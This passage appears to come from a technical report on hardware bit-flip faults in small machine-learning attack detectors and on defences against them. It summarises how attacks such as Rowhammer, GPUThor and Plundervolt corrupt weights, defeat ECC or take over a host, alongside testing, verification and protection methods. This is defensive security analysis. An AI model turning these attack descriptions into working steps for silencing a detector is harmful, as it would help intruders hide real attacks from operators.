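Most faults in the tree have little effect because each sample passes through only a few of the comparisons. The exception is the comparison at the top, called the root, which every sample passes through. In the two kinds of tree that the team analysed by depth, a fault at the root lowered recall by 19.5 points on average and by up to 60. Faults more than ten levels down had almost no effect on average recall. A linear detector has no such rarely used parts, because every weight contributes to every score.

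An attacker who can choose the fault needs only one to ruin either detector. The share of harmful sites can be a misleading guide to the risk from random faults. The linear detector has the larger share, but the test found 154 harmful sites in the tree and only seven in the linear detector, so a random fault somewhere in the hardware is more likely to hit a harmful site in the tree.

The two lists of fault sites are not quite comparable, however. The linear detector has four weights but only 25 fault sites, fewer than the 32 bits in a single weight, so the team must have flipped only selected bits of each weight. In the tree, they flipped all 32 bits of each threshold, including low-order bits that hardly change its value. This difference in method may explain some of the gap between 3.9 and 28 per cent.

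### Results from 128 detectors

The same pattern appears in the averages for whole families of detectors:

| Type of detector | Number tested | Fault sites | Evasion, % | False-alarm flood, % | Metric-silent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 52 | 866,056 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 70.2 |
| Rule lists | 26 | 375,109 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 65.4 |
| Weighted sums and small neural networks | 40 | 12,410 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 30.9 |
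| Bayesian models | 6 | 18,100 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 53.2 |

These figures cover the 128 detectors whose tests the team completed. The paper's abstract gives 5.3 per cent for trees instead of 5.7 because that average also includes detectors whose tests ran out of time. The 12 detectors with unfinished tests contain 77 per cent of all the fault sites, so the completed tests are weak evidence about the largest detectors.

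The table leaves out four of the 128. These four classify a sample by comparing it with stored examples, and the team injected faults only into the votes, not into the examples. The team suspects that the memory holding those examples is the most consequential place it did not test.

Detectors with fewer inputs are cheaper to build, and four counters catch almost as much malware as sixteen. But fewer inputs made the linear detectors more fragile. The share of evasion faults in three of them changed as follows:

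| Linear detector | 16 inputs, % | 4 inputs, % | 2 inputs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by stochastic gradient descent | 18.8 | 28.0 | 46.7 |
| Support vector machine | 23.5 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| Logistic regression | 14.1 | 24.0 | 33.3 |

Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues attribute the larger share of harmful sites to each remaining weight having more influence on the decision. But the number of harmful sites may not have risen. The first detector's four-input version has 25 sites, which would be consistent with testing five bits in each of four weights and a bias. If so, the versions with 16, 4 and 2 inputs have 85, 25 and 15 sites, and the published shares correspond to 16, 7 and 7 evasion faults. Removing inputs would then have removed a larger proportion of the harmless sites than of the harmful ones.

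All these results come from simulated faults in the detector's comparisons, rules and weights. The team did not inject faults into a physical chip, or into a model of its individual circuits, where one disturbance might affect several comparisons at once. They also did not measure how well the damaged detectors recognise unseen programs. The results help to compare designs and find weak points, but they do not give the probability that a real pulse or voltage drop would hide an attack.

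### Ten classifiers that vote

A group of classifiers can tolerate a fault in one member if the others outvote it. The malware study tested two ways of building such a group. Bagging trains ten classifiers on different random samples of the training data and gives each an equal vote. Boosting trains them one after another, each with more emphasis on the samples that the earlier ones got wrong, and gives better classifiers more weight in the vote.

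| Classifier with four inputs | Evasion faults alone, % | With boosting, % | With bagging, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detector | 28.00 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 22.58 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Decision tree with 115 comparisons | 3.94 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Tree designed for continuous data | 2.94 | 4.11 | 0 |

In the 27 comparisons that the team completed, bagging reduced the share of evasion faults in 26, while boosting increased it in two.

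With equal votes, a broken member can change the result only when the others are nearly tied. If an alarm takes six of ten votes and one member always outputs "benign", the fault makes the group miss only the malware samples that would have had exactly six votes, including that member's. With boosting, a member with a large weight can outvote several others, so a fault in it can decide the result. A bit flip can also make a stored vote weight enormous.

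A fault-tolerant group can still be a poor detector. After its worst single fault, the bagged neural network had a recall of 63.6 per cent. Since no fault lowered its recall by five points or more, its recall must have been below 68.6 per cent when it was intact. The share of evasion faults measures only the effect of damage, so an owner also needs to know the intact detector's recall.

Ten classifiers take ten times the circuit area of one, which matters on a chip. For a small detector that runs as software and scores one record a minute, the extra computing time is negligible. But voting protects only against faults in parts that each classifier has its own copy of. A fault in a shared alarm threshold, set of standardization constants or data feed affects all ten classifiers in the same way.

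### Choosing which parts to protect

The test also shows which parts of the detector most need protection. For each comparison or weight, the tester records the largest loss of recall that any single fault in it causes. To keep the worst loss within a chosen limit, the owner must protect every part whose recorded loss exceeds that limit. If five parts have recorded losses of 60, 25, 8, 3 and 1 points, protecting the first two reduces the worst loss to 8 points, and protecting the third as well reduces it to 3.

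Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues applied this rule to the tree with 3,910 fault sites. Protecting 16 of its 115 comparisons, along with their thresholds, reduced the predicted worst loss from 60.1 to 3.3 points. Because 3.3 is below the five-point limit, those 16 comparisons must contain all 154 evasion faults. The team estimated that this protection would add 35 per cent to the detector's circuit area.

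The best part to protect depends on whether faults are random or caused by an attacker. Suppose that one part has a single fault that causes a loss of 60 points and many harmless ones, while a second part has 30 faults that each cause a loss of 3 points. An owner worried about an attacker should protect the first part. An owner worried about ageing chips or radiation might protect the second, because its losses add up to 90 points.

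Revealing a fault is often enough, even without correcting it, because the system can then switch to another way of checking for malware. The team estimates that correcting a fault by building the part three times and taking a majority vote adds about 2.3 times the part's area, while a second copy that only reveals a disagreement adds about 1.15 times.

The 3.3 points are a prediction from the original test, based on the assumption that the protection corrects every fault in the 16 comparisons and never fails itself. The team has not yet built the protected version. The figure also applies to only one fault at a time. If an attacker can cause several faults in the unprotected comparisons, the small losses might add up.

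### Testing every fault or a random sample

Only exhaustive testing, which injects every fault on the list, is sure to find the worst fault. The malware study tested 101 of its detectors this way. For others, the full list was too long, so the team injected a random sample of faults.

A random sample is good at estimating shares. The number of faults needed to estimate the share of evasion faults to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, is at most

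n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for a share of one half, at which the estimate varies most by chance. The formula has the same form as the one for the number of labelled attacks, but here the tester can produce as many observations as computing time allows. The result is the same for a list of a hundred thousand faults as for a list of a hundred million.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst fault. The Chalmers network has 3,301 weights and biases of 64 bits each, or 211,264 bits. If a fault in exactly one of those bits could stop the detector from raising alarms, a random sample of 9,600 would miss it about 95 per cent of the time. Even with 64 such bits, the sample would have a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. Finding no evasion faults in a random sample, as in some of the zero results for large voting groups, therefore does not rule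 out a few very harmful ones.

The owner of a detector this size can avoid that risk by testing every bit. One channel's recordings contain 10,080 records, covering normal operation and the six attack conditions. At the speed Knapińska and Furdek measured on a laptop, scoring them all takes at most 0.6 seconds, so testing all 211,264 bits would take about 35 hours, or less if several computers shared the work. Testing a random sample of 9,600 bits would take about an hour and a half, so it is a sensible quick check between full tests.

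Detectors that keep learning while in use are harder to test. If the program updates the model after every 100 records, a new version appears every hour and forty minutes, long before a full test of the old one could finish. The owner could run the full test on the version that first goes into service and, after each update, test only the stored numbers that are most harmful according to the gradient. Or the owner could collect updates and install a new version once a week, after a full test.

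Researchers working on larger models have tried to learn more from each injected fault. *ISimDL* (2023) compares random sampling with methods that target sensitive places. About 80 per cent of the faults injected by the targeted methods caused errors, but these methods covered only about 20 per cent of the possible faults. Random sampling can reach every fault, though most of those it picks are harmless. *ISimDL* proposes a compromise that starts with the faults most likely to cause errors and then works through the rest.

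Another way to save time is to group the stored values, as Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, propose. The same flip can have opposite effects on different numbers. Flipping the first exponent bit turns 0.5 into an enormous number, but it turns 3 into almost zero. Their program groups values that a flip changes by a similar amount, then injects more faults into groups that are common and whose effect is hard to predict. They tested it on the intermediate results of a small image classifier:

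| Method | Faults injected | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault | 9,437,184 | Not reported |
| Earlier sampling method | 740,354 | 7 hours 13 minutes |
| Grouping by value | 34,934 | 28 minutes |

The estimates by Bires and colleagues stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive result. But they estimated how often a fault changes the classifier's answer, counting all changes alike. A detector's owner would have to count missed attacks separately, and would still get an average rate rather than the worst case. They also considered only independent single-bit flips, whereas a real disturbance can change several bits at once.

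### Proving that no flip does harm

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which can cover every possible record within a stated range, whereas fault injection tests only the records in the test set. The verification program either proves that no bit flip of the stated kind changes the detector's answer for any record in that range, or produces a flip and a record for which the answer changes.

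For example, the linear detector from the section on hardware faults computes 0.5E + 0.2V − 0.5P from the error rate E, the variation in power V and the received power P, and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. Suppose that in an attack E lies between 8 and 10, V between 5 and 7, and P between 4 and 5. The lowest possible score is 4 + 1 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the intact detector always raises an alarm.

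With 8-bit weights at a scale of 0.1, the detector stores the weight on V as the integer 2. Flipping any of the seven bits after the sign bit gives a weight from 0 to 6.6. For every weight in that range, the score is at least 4 + 0 − 2.5 = 1.5, so a single calculation proves that all seven flips are harmless for this attack. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −12.6. The score is then at most −60, and the detector misses every record of the attack.

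*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to networks with several layers. Its program, BFAVerifier, treats one stored number at a time as a range and calculates which outputs are possible. If the result is too imprecise, it splits the range in half and tries again. For any numbers it still cannot prove safe, it writes the problem as equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. Working with ranges took about 15 hours of computing time for one set of 8-bit networks, compared with about 488 hours for checking each flip separately.

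One test of the program BFAVerifier used small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. In each of 165 tasks, the program checked whether changing up to one, two or four bits of a single stored number could make a network violate a safety rule that it normally obeys. It proved that this was impossible in 14 tasks, found a harmful change in 133, and ran out of time after an hour in the other 18. But it quickly showed that changing most of the stored numbers was harmless (on average, between 98.0 and 99.9 per cent of them, depending on the rule), so a random test would have hit mostly harmless ones.

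One wrong answer is enough to fail the proof, even if the flip would barely lower recall, so a harmful flip in this sense may not be an evasion fault. The owner can inject the flips the program finds and measure their effect on recall. The numbers the program could not clear also form a short list for protection.

Network size is the main limit on such proofs. Zhang and colleagues got an answer for all 2,160 tasks on networks that read handwritten digits and had up to five layers of 50 neurons. With five layers of 100 neurons, they ran out of time on 54 of 360 tasks. In the worst case, the difficulty grows so fast with network size that faster computers help only a little. The Chalmers network is smaller than any of these, so its size should not prevent a proof, but nobody has reported one.

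BFAVerifier works with integer weights, so a detector's number format could be a problem. Zhang and colleagues left floating-point models for later. They argued that proofs would rarely succeed on them, because almost every such model has a bit flip that breaks it, and recommended attacking or testing those models instead. The owner of a floating-point detector could convert it to 8-bit integers, repeat the injection test and then attempt the proof.

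A proof also holds only under its assumptions, so it does not cover an attack that produces measurements outside the stated range or a fault that changes two stored numbers instead of one. Testing every pair of faults by injection is impractical too, because the 211,264 bits of the Chalmers network form 22 billion pairs, and testing them all on the laptop would take more than 400 years.

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) explains why proofs become harder when many weights may be wrong at once. Ordinary verification programs treat the weights as fixed, so each layer multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers and the equations stay simple. If the weights are also unknown, the equations contain products of unknowns. Wurm proved that, even if the error in each weight is tiny, no compact translation can turn this problem into the form that standard solvers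 handle, unless two classes of problems that theorists treat as different turn out to be the same.

That result applies to weights that can take any value within a range, as in chips that store them as analogue quantities. A bit flip has only a limited number of possible results. Wurm also leaves open how hard the problem is when only one weight is uncertain. He notes that the difficulty fits with current practice, since engineers rely on redundancy and error-correcting codes for stored weights instead of trying to prove that errors in them are harmless.

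## Protecting the model and the machine it runs on

An owner can use fault injection to find which stored numbers can silence a detector, but it does not stop an attacker from reaching them. Engineers usually start by limiting which programs can run near the detector, then control what the computer loads, and finally add checks on the memory and the calculation. The early steps are mostly cheap and stop easy attacks, such as changing a threshold in a settings file, but the later steps are needed against attacks that flip bits.

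### Isolation

A detector should have its own computer, with only the programs it needs. Rowhammer and the attacks that slow a detector down both start with a hostile program on the same machine, and each program the owner removes is one fewer that an attacker could exploit. The computer shouldn't have a web browser, because *SMASH* (2021) caused Rowhammer bit flips from JavaScript, the code that web pages run on a visitor's computer. The owner of a small model can also leave out the GPU, which rules out attacks on GPU memory.

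The programs that remain should have only the permissions they need, a rule known as least privilege. For a detector like the ones at Chalmers, the permissions might look like this:

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry collector | Receivers | New records in the database |
| Detector | Database, model, settings | Scores and alarms |
| Training program, on another computer | A copy of the database | A proposed new model |
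| Installer, started by an engineer | Approved models and settings | The detector's model and settings |

An intruder who breaks into the collector can then add false records, but cannot change the threshold or relabel old records. A program that continually updates the model, like the one Knapińska and Furdek use, needs constant permission to write the weights. If training moves to another computer, updates are slower because an engineer has to approve and install each new version.

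GPUBreach showed on a machine with a single user that permissions do not stop Rowhammer. Isolation makes a hostile program less likely to reach the detector's computer, but it may therefore fail to contain one that gets in.

If the detector needs a GPU, the owner should switch on the IOMMU to limit the GPU's access to main memory. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, tells administrators to check that the IOMMU is both enabled and enforcing those limits. It gives priority to shared GPUs and to machines on which users can run arbitrary code.

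A computer in a roadside cabinet also needs physical protection. A locked metal case makes it harder to hold a coil close to the chip, and a switch on the cabinet door can trigger an alert when someone opens it.

### Signed files

A digital signature reveals any change made to a file after an engineer approved it. The engineer's computer calculates a hash, a short number that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The detector's computer holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If the check fails, the detector program does not load the file.

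The signature has to cover the settings as well as the model. Otherwise an intruder can still silence the detector by shortening the alarm window. The signed package should contain the weights, the threshold, the alarm rule, the standardization constants and the library versions. It also needs a version number, and the loading program must reject any package older than the one installed. Without that check, an intruder can reinstall last year's model, which still has a valid signature but misses a kind of jamming that the current model catches.

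Checking a signature on a small model takes a few milliseconds at most. Protecting the private key takes more work. Stuxnet, for example, installed drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. A poisoned model can also carry a valid signature, because the engineer signs whatever training produces.

Cryptography can protect telemetry in a similar way. Each receiver can add a code to every record, calculating it from the measurements, the channel's name, the time and a secret key. The detector can then reject a record that someone altered on the way, or an old one that someone sent again. But an intruder who controls the receiver can produce a correct code for false measurements. Stuxnet had taken over the controllers that reported the readings, so these codes would not have exposed the recorded readings it played back.

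### Measured start-up and attestation

An intruder with administrator rights can disable the program that checks signatures. Measured start-up records what the computer loads in a separate security chip, where the main processor's software cannot rewrite the record. As the computer starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

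new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. Software can extend the chain but cannot set the value directly, so a modified program cannot restore the approved value after it loads.

In attestation, a second computer requests this value by sending a new random number, which the chip signs together with the value. The second computer checks the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones. Because the random number is different each time, an intruder can't replay a response from before the break-in. Engineers can extend the chain to the model file, so that the response also shows which weights the detector loaded.

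Each legitimate update changes the expected value, so someone has to keep the approved list current. If every routine update causes a failed check, staff may start to ignore them. Attestation also does not assess the quality of approved software, so a library whose hash is on the list passes even if it has an undiscovered bug.

Most importantly for a detector, the chip records what the computer loaded, which may differ from what is in memory now. Suppose the detector starts at 8:00 with the approved model, and an electromagnetic pulse corrupts a weight at 8:01. At 9:00 the chip still reports the approved value, and it will until the next restart. Rowhammer and GPUBreach's change to the mathematics library also alter memory after loading, so the chip misses them too.

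Frequent reloading narrows the gap, and reloading was enough to repair the USB device that Kučerák and colleagues tested. A 26-kilobyte network loads quickly enough for a program to read and verify a fresh copy before every score. An attacker would then have to corrupt the model again in about eight of every ten minutes to hide a jamming attack from the rule of three flags.

### Confidential computing

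Confidential computing protects a running program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks other software from reading or changing it. Attestation then verifies the protected program. An administrator's account no longer gives an intruder access to the weights in memory, which is useful on a rented server.

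Encryption alone does not make flipped bits harmless. Memory encryption typically works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a single flip in an encrypted block turns the whole block into random data when the processor decrypts it. In the Chalmers network, a block holds two weights of eight bytes each. A random floating-point number of that length has a magnitude above 32,768 about half the time. A flip in encrypted memory could therefore do as much damage as a chosen one, although the attacker could not choose the sign of the resulting weight.

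Some systems add a check value for each piece of memory and stop if the memory doesn't match it. Intel's SGX was an early example, and *SGX-Bomb* (2017) used Rowhammer to make the check fail, which froze the whole processor until a restart. A frozen detector is at least easier to notice than one with corrupted weights.

This protection does not cover faults in the processor itself. In the Plundervolt attack, disclosed in 2019, a program with administrator rights lowered the processor's supply voltage through a software setting. Multiplications inside SGX then gave wrong results even though the protected memory was intact. Intel responded with an update that lets owners lock the setting. The slowdown from encryption hardly matters for a small detector, but the owner needs a processor that supports it and engineers who can maintain it. The protection also helps little if the telemetry already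 contains false values, because the protected program calculates with whatever it receives.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each group of data bits, so that the memory hardware can repair small errors. The common scheme corrects one flipped bit in a group and reports two. A miniature version protects four data bits with four check bits, in positions numbered 0 to 7. The data sit in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The hardware sets the other four bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

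- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- The overall check covers all eight positions.

When a single bit in positions 1 to 7 flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. The overall check fails for an odd number of flips and passes for an even number. For the data 1011, three cases come out as follows:

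| Flipped positions | Failed numbered checks | Overall check | Response | Data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Fails | Flips position 6 back | 1011, correct |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 | Passes | Reports an error it cannot correct | Known to be unreliable |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 and 4 | Fails | Flips position 7 | 0110, wrong |

In the last case, the checks give the same result as a single flip in position 7, so the hardware flips a bit that was correct, counts one repaired error and passes on the wrong data. With two flips in the data and one in a check bit, three of the four data bits end up wrong.

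NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from the errors they caused that each group has 16 bytes of data and one byte of check bits. Eight check bits can guarantee that every double flip is reported for at most 120 data bits, but 16 bytes is 128 bits, so either the real layout differs a little or some double flips also escape. The check bits take up 6.25 per cent of the memory, and ECC can slow a GPU by up to 10 per cent.

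### NVIDIA's advice and GPUThor

NVIDIA recommended ECC in July 2025, after GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on GPU memory. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically, while owners of earlier models had to check the setting. AMD also pointed to ECC in its bulletin on GPUHammer and promised that the hardware would either fix or report corruption, but that promise doesn't cover the case of three bit flips.

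ECC stopped the attacks of the time, GPUHammer and GPUBreach, because they caused so few bit flips that two rarely fell into the same 16 bytes.

GPUThor causes far more bit flips than GPUHammer. Earlier GPU attacks hid the damaging rows from the memory's built-in protection by mixing in decoy rows, which they accessed about as often. The GPU normally merges repeated requests for the same row, which limits how often an attack can access it. Lin and colleagues found that it does not merge requests that come from different groups of threads and concern different parts of the row. They also found that the protection acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which left time for longer attack patterns. Using both findings, they accessed the damaging rows at 6.6 times GPUHammer's rate.

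They tested four banks of memory on each of four workstation cards, with ECC off, and counted how many flips fell into the same 16 bytes:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 73,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 378,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

The GPUThor paper demonstrates a takeover of the host computer with ECC enabled on only one card, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports it for all four. The other three cards were rented from a cloud company that did not let customers enable ECC. The double and triple bit flips on those cards are good evidence that ECC would fail there too, but nobody has shown a complete attack on them.

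On the A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues found 94 errors that the hardware reported but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. They also found one triple bit flip that the hardware miscorrected without stopping any programs.

The reported errors cause an outage of the detector. Takeover of the computer is worse because the attacker can leave the detector running with altered numbers. Like GPUBreach, GPUThor takes over the computer by corrupting the GPU's memory tables, and 26 of the 94 reported errors hit a suitable place. The GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after such an error, and the attack needed less than one millisecond to gain unlimited rights on the host, but it worked only with the IOMMU off. The attack using the miscorrected triple flip succeeded even with the IOMMU on because it had no deadline.

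Finding the right bits took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes. Switching on the IOMMU would have left an attacker only one of the 27 usable errors for taking over the host, but one is enough if the attacker has time to search for it.

Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in April 2026, and according to The Next Web, NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August, four days before the paper appeared. OSG summarises NVIDIA's advice as to use ECC together with the IOMMU, choose data-centre cards for higher assurance, review who shares each GPU, and monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. It warns that neither ECC alone nor a new driver fully solves the problem. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November.

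Error counts can reveal the attack, because hammering causes many corrected errors before it produces a useful triple flip. But the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The GPU also replaces damaged rows with spare ones, so a burst of replacements is another warning sign. However, a miscorrected triple flip does not trigger a replacement.

The same attack patterns caused no flips on several other cards:

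- the A10, the mobile RTX 3080 and the RTX 4090;
- the L4 and the L40;
- the workstation cards of the newer Ada generation;
- the A30, which uses a different type of memory called HBM2.

The team tested one gigabyte of memory on each card. They note that these cards may have a different protection that calls for a different pattern, so the tests don't prove them safe. The list also leaves out some cards, such as the RTX 3060, on which GeForge had already flipped bits. Data-centre cards such as the A100 can keep one program's memory error from stopping the others. But their ECC has the same strength, so a triple flip could still get past it if anyone finds a way to cause one on those cards.

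A small detector without a GPU relies on ECC in main memory, which researchers have also defeated on the older DDR3 and DDR4 modules. On DDR5, Rowhammer has worked despite error correction inside the chips. ECC is still worth using because it repairs nearly all accidental flips and forces an attacker to flip several bits in the same group instead of a single bit. Stronger codes and memory that counts accesses to each row would protect better, but both require new hardware.

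### Checking the weights while the detector runs

Software can check for corrupted weights however the corruption happened. The simplest check compares the sum of the weights with its correct value. The small linear detector from the section on hardware faults stores its weights as the integers 5, 2 and −5, which add up to 2. If the sign bit of the first weight flips, that weight becomes −123 and the sum becomes −126, so the check detects the error.

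A plain sum does not detect two errors that cancel. Suppose the sign bit of the third weight flips as well, so that −5 becomes 123. The sum is 2 again, although the detector now misses the attack record and flags the normal one. An attacker who knows which weights belong to a sum can choose such pairs. RADAR and HASHTAG, both from 2021, were early run-time checks for neural networks. RADAR uses short signatures of groups of weights, and HASHTAG uses hashes.

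With a cryptographic hash, errors cannot practically cancel each other out. Large models take time to hash, so researchers look for lighter checks. But an ordinary processor hashes 26 kilobytes in well under a millisecond, so the owner of a small detector can check every weight, bias, threshold and constant before each score. If the hash is wrong, the program reloads the approved model and reports the error.

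The reference hash must be stored where an attacker can't change it. An intruder with full control of the computer can replace the hash or remove the check, so the comparison is more trustworthy on another machine. An attacker can also change the model in the short interval between the check and the calculation, and the hash doesn't detect processor faults or changes to program code. If the model keeps learning, the program has to store a new hash after every update, including harmful ones.

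Encoding allows each stored weight to be checked on its own. Suppose each 8-bit weight takes up 12 bits of memory. There are 4,096 patterns of 12 bits but only 256 possible weights, so the designer can choose 256 valid patterns that differ from one another in several bits. Flipping one bit then always produces an invalid pattern. DeepNcode protects neural networks this way. The encoding in this example uses 50% more memory, and an attacker who can flip enough bits to turn one valid pattern into another still goes undetected.

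*Keyed check bits* can repair weights as well as reveal errors. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) first injects flips into each layer to find the sensitive ones. The version for language models groups the top four bits from each of 12 weights and calculates 88 check bits, enough to correct any 12 flips in the group. Each weight has one sign bit, so an attacker who flips every sign bit causes only 12 errors per group, which can all be corrected.

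SANAI hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory. A secret key determines where the check bits are and which weights form a group. The grouping matters because a chosen-flip attack concentrates on a few important weights. One test used a lighter code that corrects up to four errors in a group of 24 weights. In that test, 500 chosen flips lowered the accuracy of a classifier of ten kinds of image to 10.1 per cent. When neighbouring weights formed the groups, 22 groups had more errors than the code could correct, and accuracy stayed at 10.1 per cent. With the secret grouping, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9 per cent.

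The method failed for one of the six combinations of model and data. An image classifier with 1,000 classes stayed at 1.5 per cent accuracy even after the program corrected every protected group, because the flips had also damaged the unprotected 90 per cent of its weights.

Rahaman and colleagues did test SANAI against attackers who know how it works, using a language model with half a billion parameters. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Without protection, 26 flips raised it from about 18 to 11,935. What an attacker achieved against SANAI depended on how much of it was secret:

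| What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|
| The code, with a public grouping | About 600 errors do as much damage as 26 did before |
| The code, but not the key | The program repairs all of up to 1,300 errors |
| The code and the key | 650 errors raise perplexity to 1,170, against 37,635 with the public grouping |

An intruder who can read the key from the detector's computer can attack the detector much more easily than one who can't, but less easily than if the grouping were public.

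A hardware version of the check adds 0.41 per cent to the area of a small AI chip and 0.63 per cent to its power consumption, and causes no delay. It detects every single flip but leaves the repair to software. The designers also tried a version that repairs errors on the spot. Like ordinary ECC, it can miscorrect blocks with more errors than it can handle, and it did so in 44 to 47 per cent of them.

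SANAI's main advantage is that it saves memory, which matters little for a small detector. If the 3,200 weights of the Chalmers network were 8-bit integers, the check bits would take about three kilobytes, which any computer can spare. A network with one hidden layer also has few insensitive layers in which to store them. The tests flipped bits in the low-precision weights of image classifiers and language models, so they don't show what happens when an attacker flips 32-bit biases, as CoarseHammer does. For a model of this size, a hash and a spare copy are simpler and cover every stored number.

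### Watching the network's activity

A corrupted weight changes a network's intermediate results, which hardware can monitor without reading the weights. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to an AI chip that record statistics for each layer, such as the share of neurons whose output is zero and how widely the outputs spread. A small trained classifier on the same chip checks whether the pattern is normal. If it is not, the system finds the layer that has changed most and moves unusual weights back towards that layer's normal range.

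BARE-AI detected bit-flip attacks with up to 98 per cent accuracy on image models and 74 to 95 per cent on language models. It adds less than 4 per cent to the chip's area, less than 3 per cent to its energy use and about 10 per cent to the time per answer, or about 6 per cent in a faster setting. These overheads do not grow with the number of flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more check bits to correct more errors. The evaluation included adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence.

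Even a monitor with 98 per cent accuracy may not be enough for a detector that scores once a minute. If 2 per cent of checks on a healthy model gave a false warning, the staff would receive about 29 false warnings a day. They could wait for several warnings in a row before acting, but that would not help if the monitor kept missing the same corrupted weight.

Whether a monitor catches a fault also depends on where the fault is. In a network with one hidden layer, a flip in the output bias can silence the detector without changing the outputs of any of the 100 hidden neurons, so counters that track only those neurons would record nothing unusual. They would also miss a changed alarm threshold. A physical attack should itself produce unusual activity in a working detector, so a monitor built only from normal records might report a damaged model when the model is working and someone is jamming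 the fibre.

The statistical repair suits a detector less well than an image classifier. Weights that are only close to the originals may restore most answers but still let weak jamming score just below the detection threshold. Reloading the approved file restores the exact weights.

### A second computer

Hardware redundancy means doing the same calculation on separate equipment and comparing the results. It detects faults that no check on stored weights can find, such as a wrong multiplication. On a chip, duplication roughly doubles the computation, but the Chalmers network needs so little computation that a second small computer can run the duplicate.

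The two computers should run the same model on the same records. Healthy copies then give the same score, apart from small rounding differences, so any larger disagreement means one of them is faulty. The owner can also raise an alarm whenever either computer flags a record. This adds no false alarms while both are healthy, because they flag the same records. An attacker who silences one computer can't stop the alarm unless the other fails too. Running several classifiers on a single computer and having them vote doesn't provide this protection.

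If the two computers fail independently, each during one physical attack in 100, both will fail together in one in 10,000. That figure no longer applies if an intruder can use the same stolen password or software flaw on both. Separate accounts, power supplies and locations make a joint failure less likely. Different operating systems also help, but maintaining both takes more work.

Both computers still depend on the same receiver, so if its readings are false, both give the same wrong answer. This is why the telemetry column has the most dashes in the table below. A dash means that the protection does little or nothing against that route.

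| Protection | Flipped bits in memory | Faults in the processor | Changed files or settings | False telemetry | Competing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer, few privileges | Keeps hostile programs out | Locked case hinders coils and probes | Stops intruders without full rights | – | Few other programs to compete |
| IOMMU | Limits takeover through a GPU | – | – | – | – |
| Signed files | – | – | Rejects them at loading | – | – |
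| Codes on each record | – | – | – | Reveals changes after the receiver | – |
| Attestation | – | – | Reveals them after a restart | – | – |
| Confidential computing | Stops on errors, if it checks memory | – | Attestation reveals a changed program | – | – |
| ECC | Corrects one per group, usually reports two | – | – | – | – |
| Hash before each score | Reveals any in the data it covers | – | Reveals them if the reference is safe | – | – |
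| SANAI | Repairs up to its limit per group | – | – | – | – |
| BARE-AI | Detects most | – | – | – | – |
| Second computer | Reveals them if only one is hit | Reveals them if only one is hit | Reveals them if only one is changed | – | The other still scores on time |

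## Noticing that the detector has failed and responding safely

Any of these protections can fail, so the operator also needs a way to tell when the detector has stopped recognising attacks. Many systems use a heartbeat, a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, another computer alerts the staff. This reveals a crash or a lost connection but not a corrupted weight, because a detector with a corrupted weight keeps sending its heartbeat.

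Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded a failure of this kind. They ran an image classifier on a small Linux computer in a proton beam, which causes faults like those that radiation causes in space. The classifier worked through ten test images in random order, in blocks of 100 answers. In one block it got the first 61 right and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten images showed a bird. Meanwhile, the other monitors looked normal:

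- The program was running and had reported no error.
- Answers arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, as before.
- The operating system's log contained no related message.
- A memory test had passed just before the block, though it covered only 0.5 per cent of the memory.
- The sampled supply voltages and currents were in their usual range.

Only a comparison with the correct answers revealed the fault. It took effect between the 61st and 62nd answers, so a test at start-up would have missed it. A detector stuck in the same way on "no attack" would pass all of these checks. The experiment produced only two episodes of wrong answers, too few to show how common such episodes are.

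### Known-answer tests

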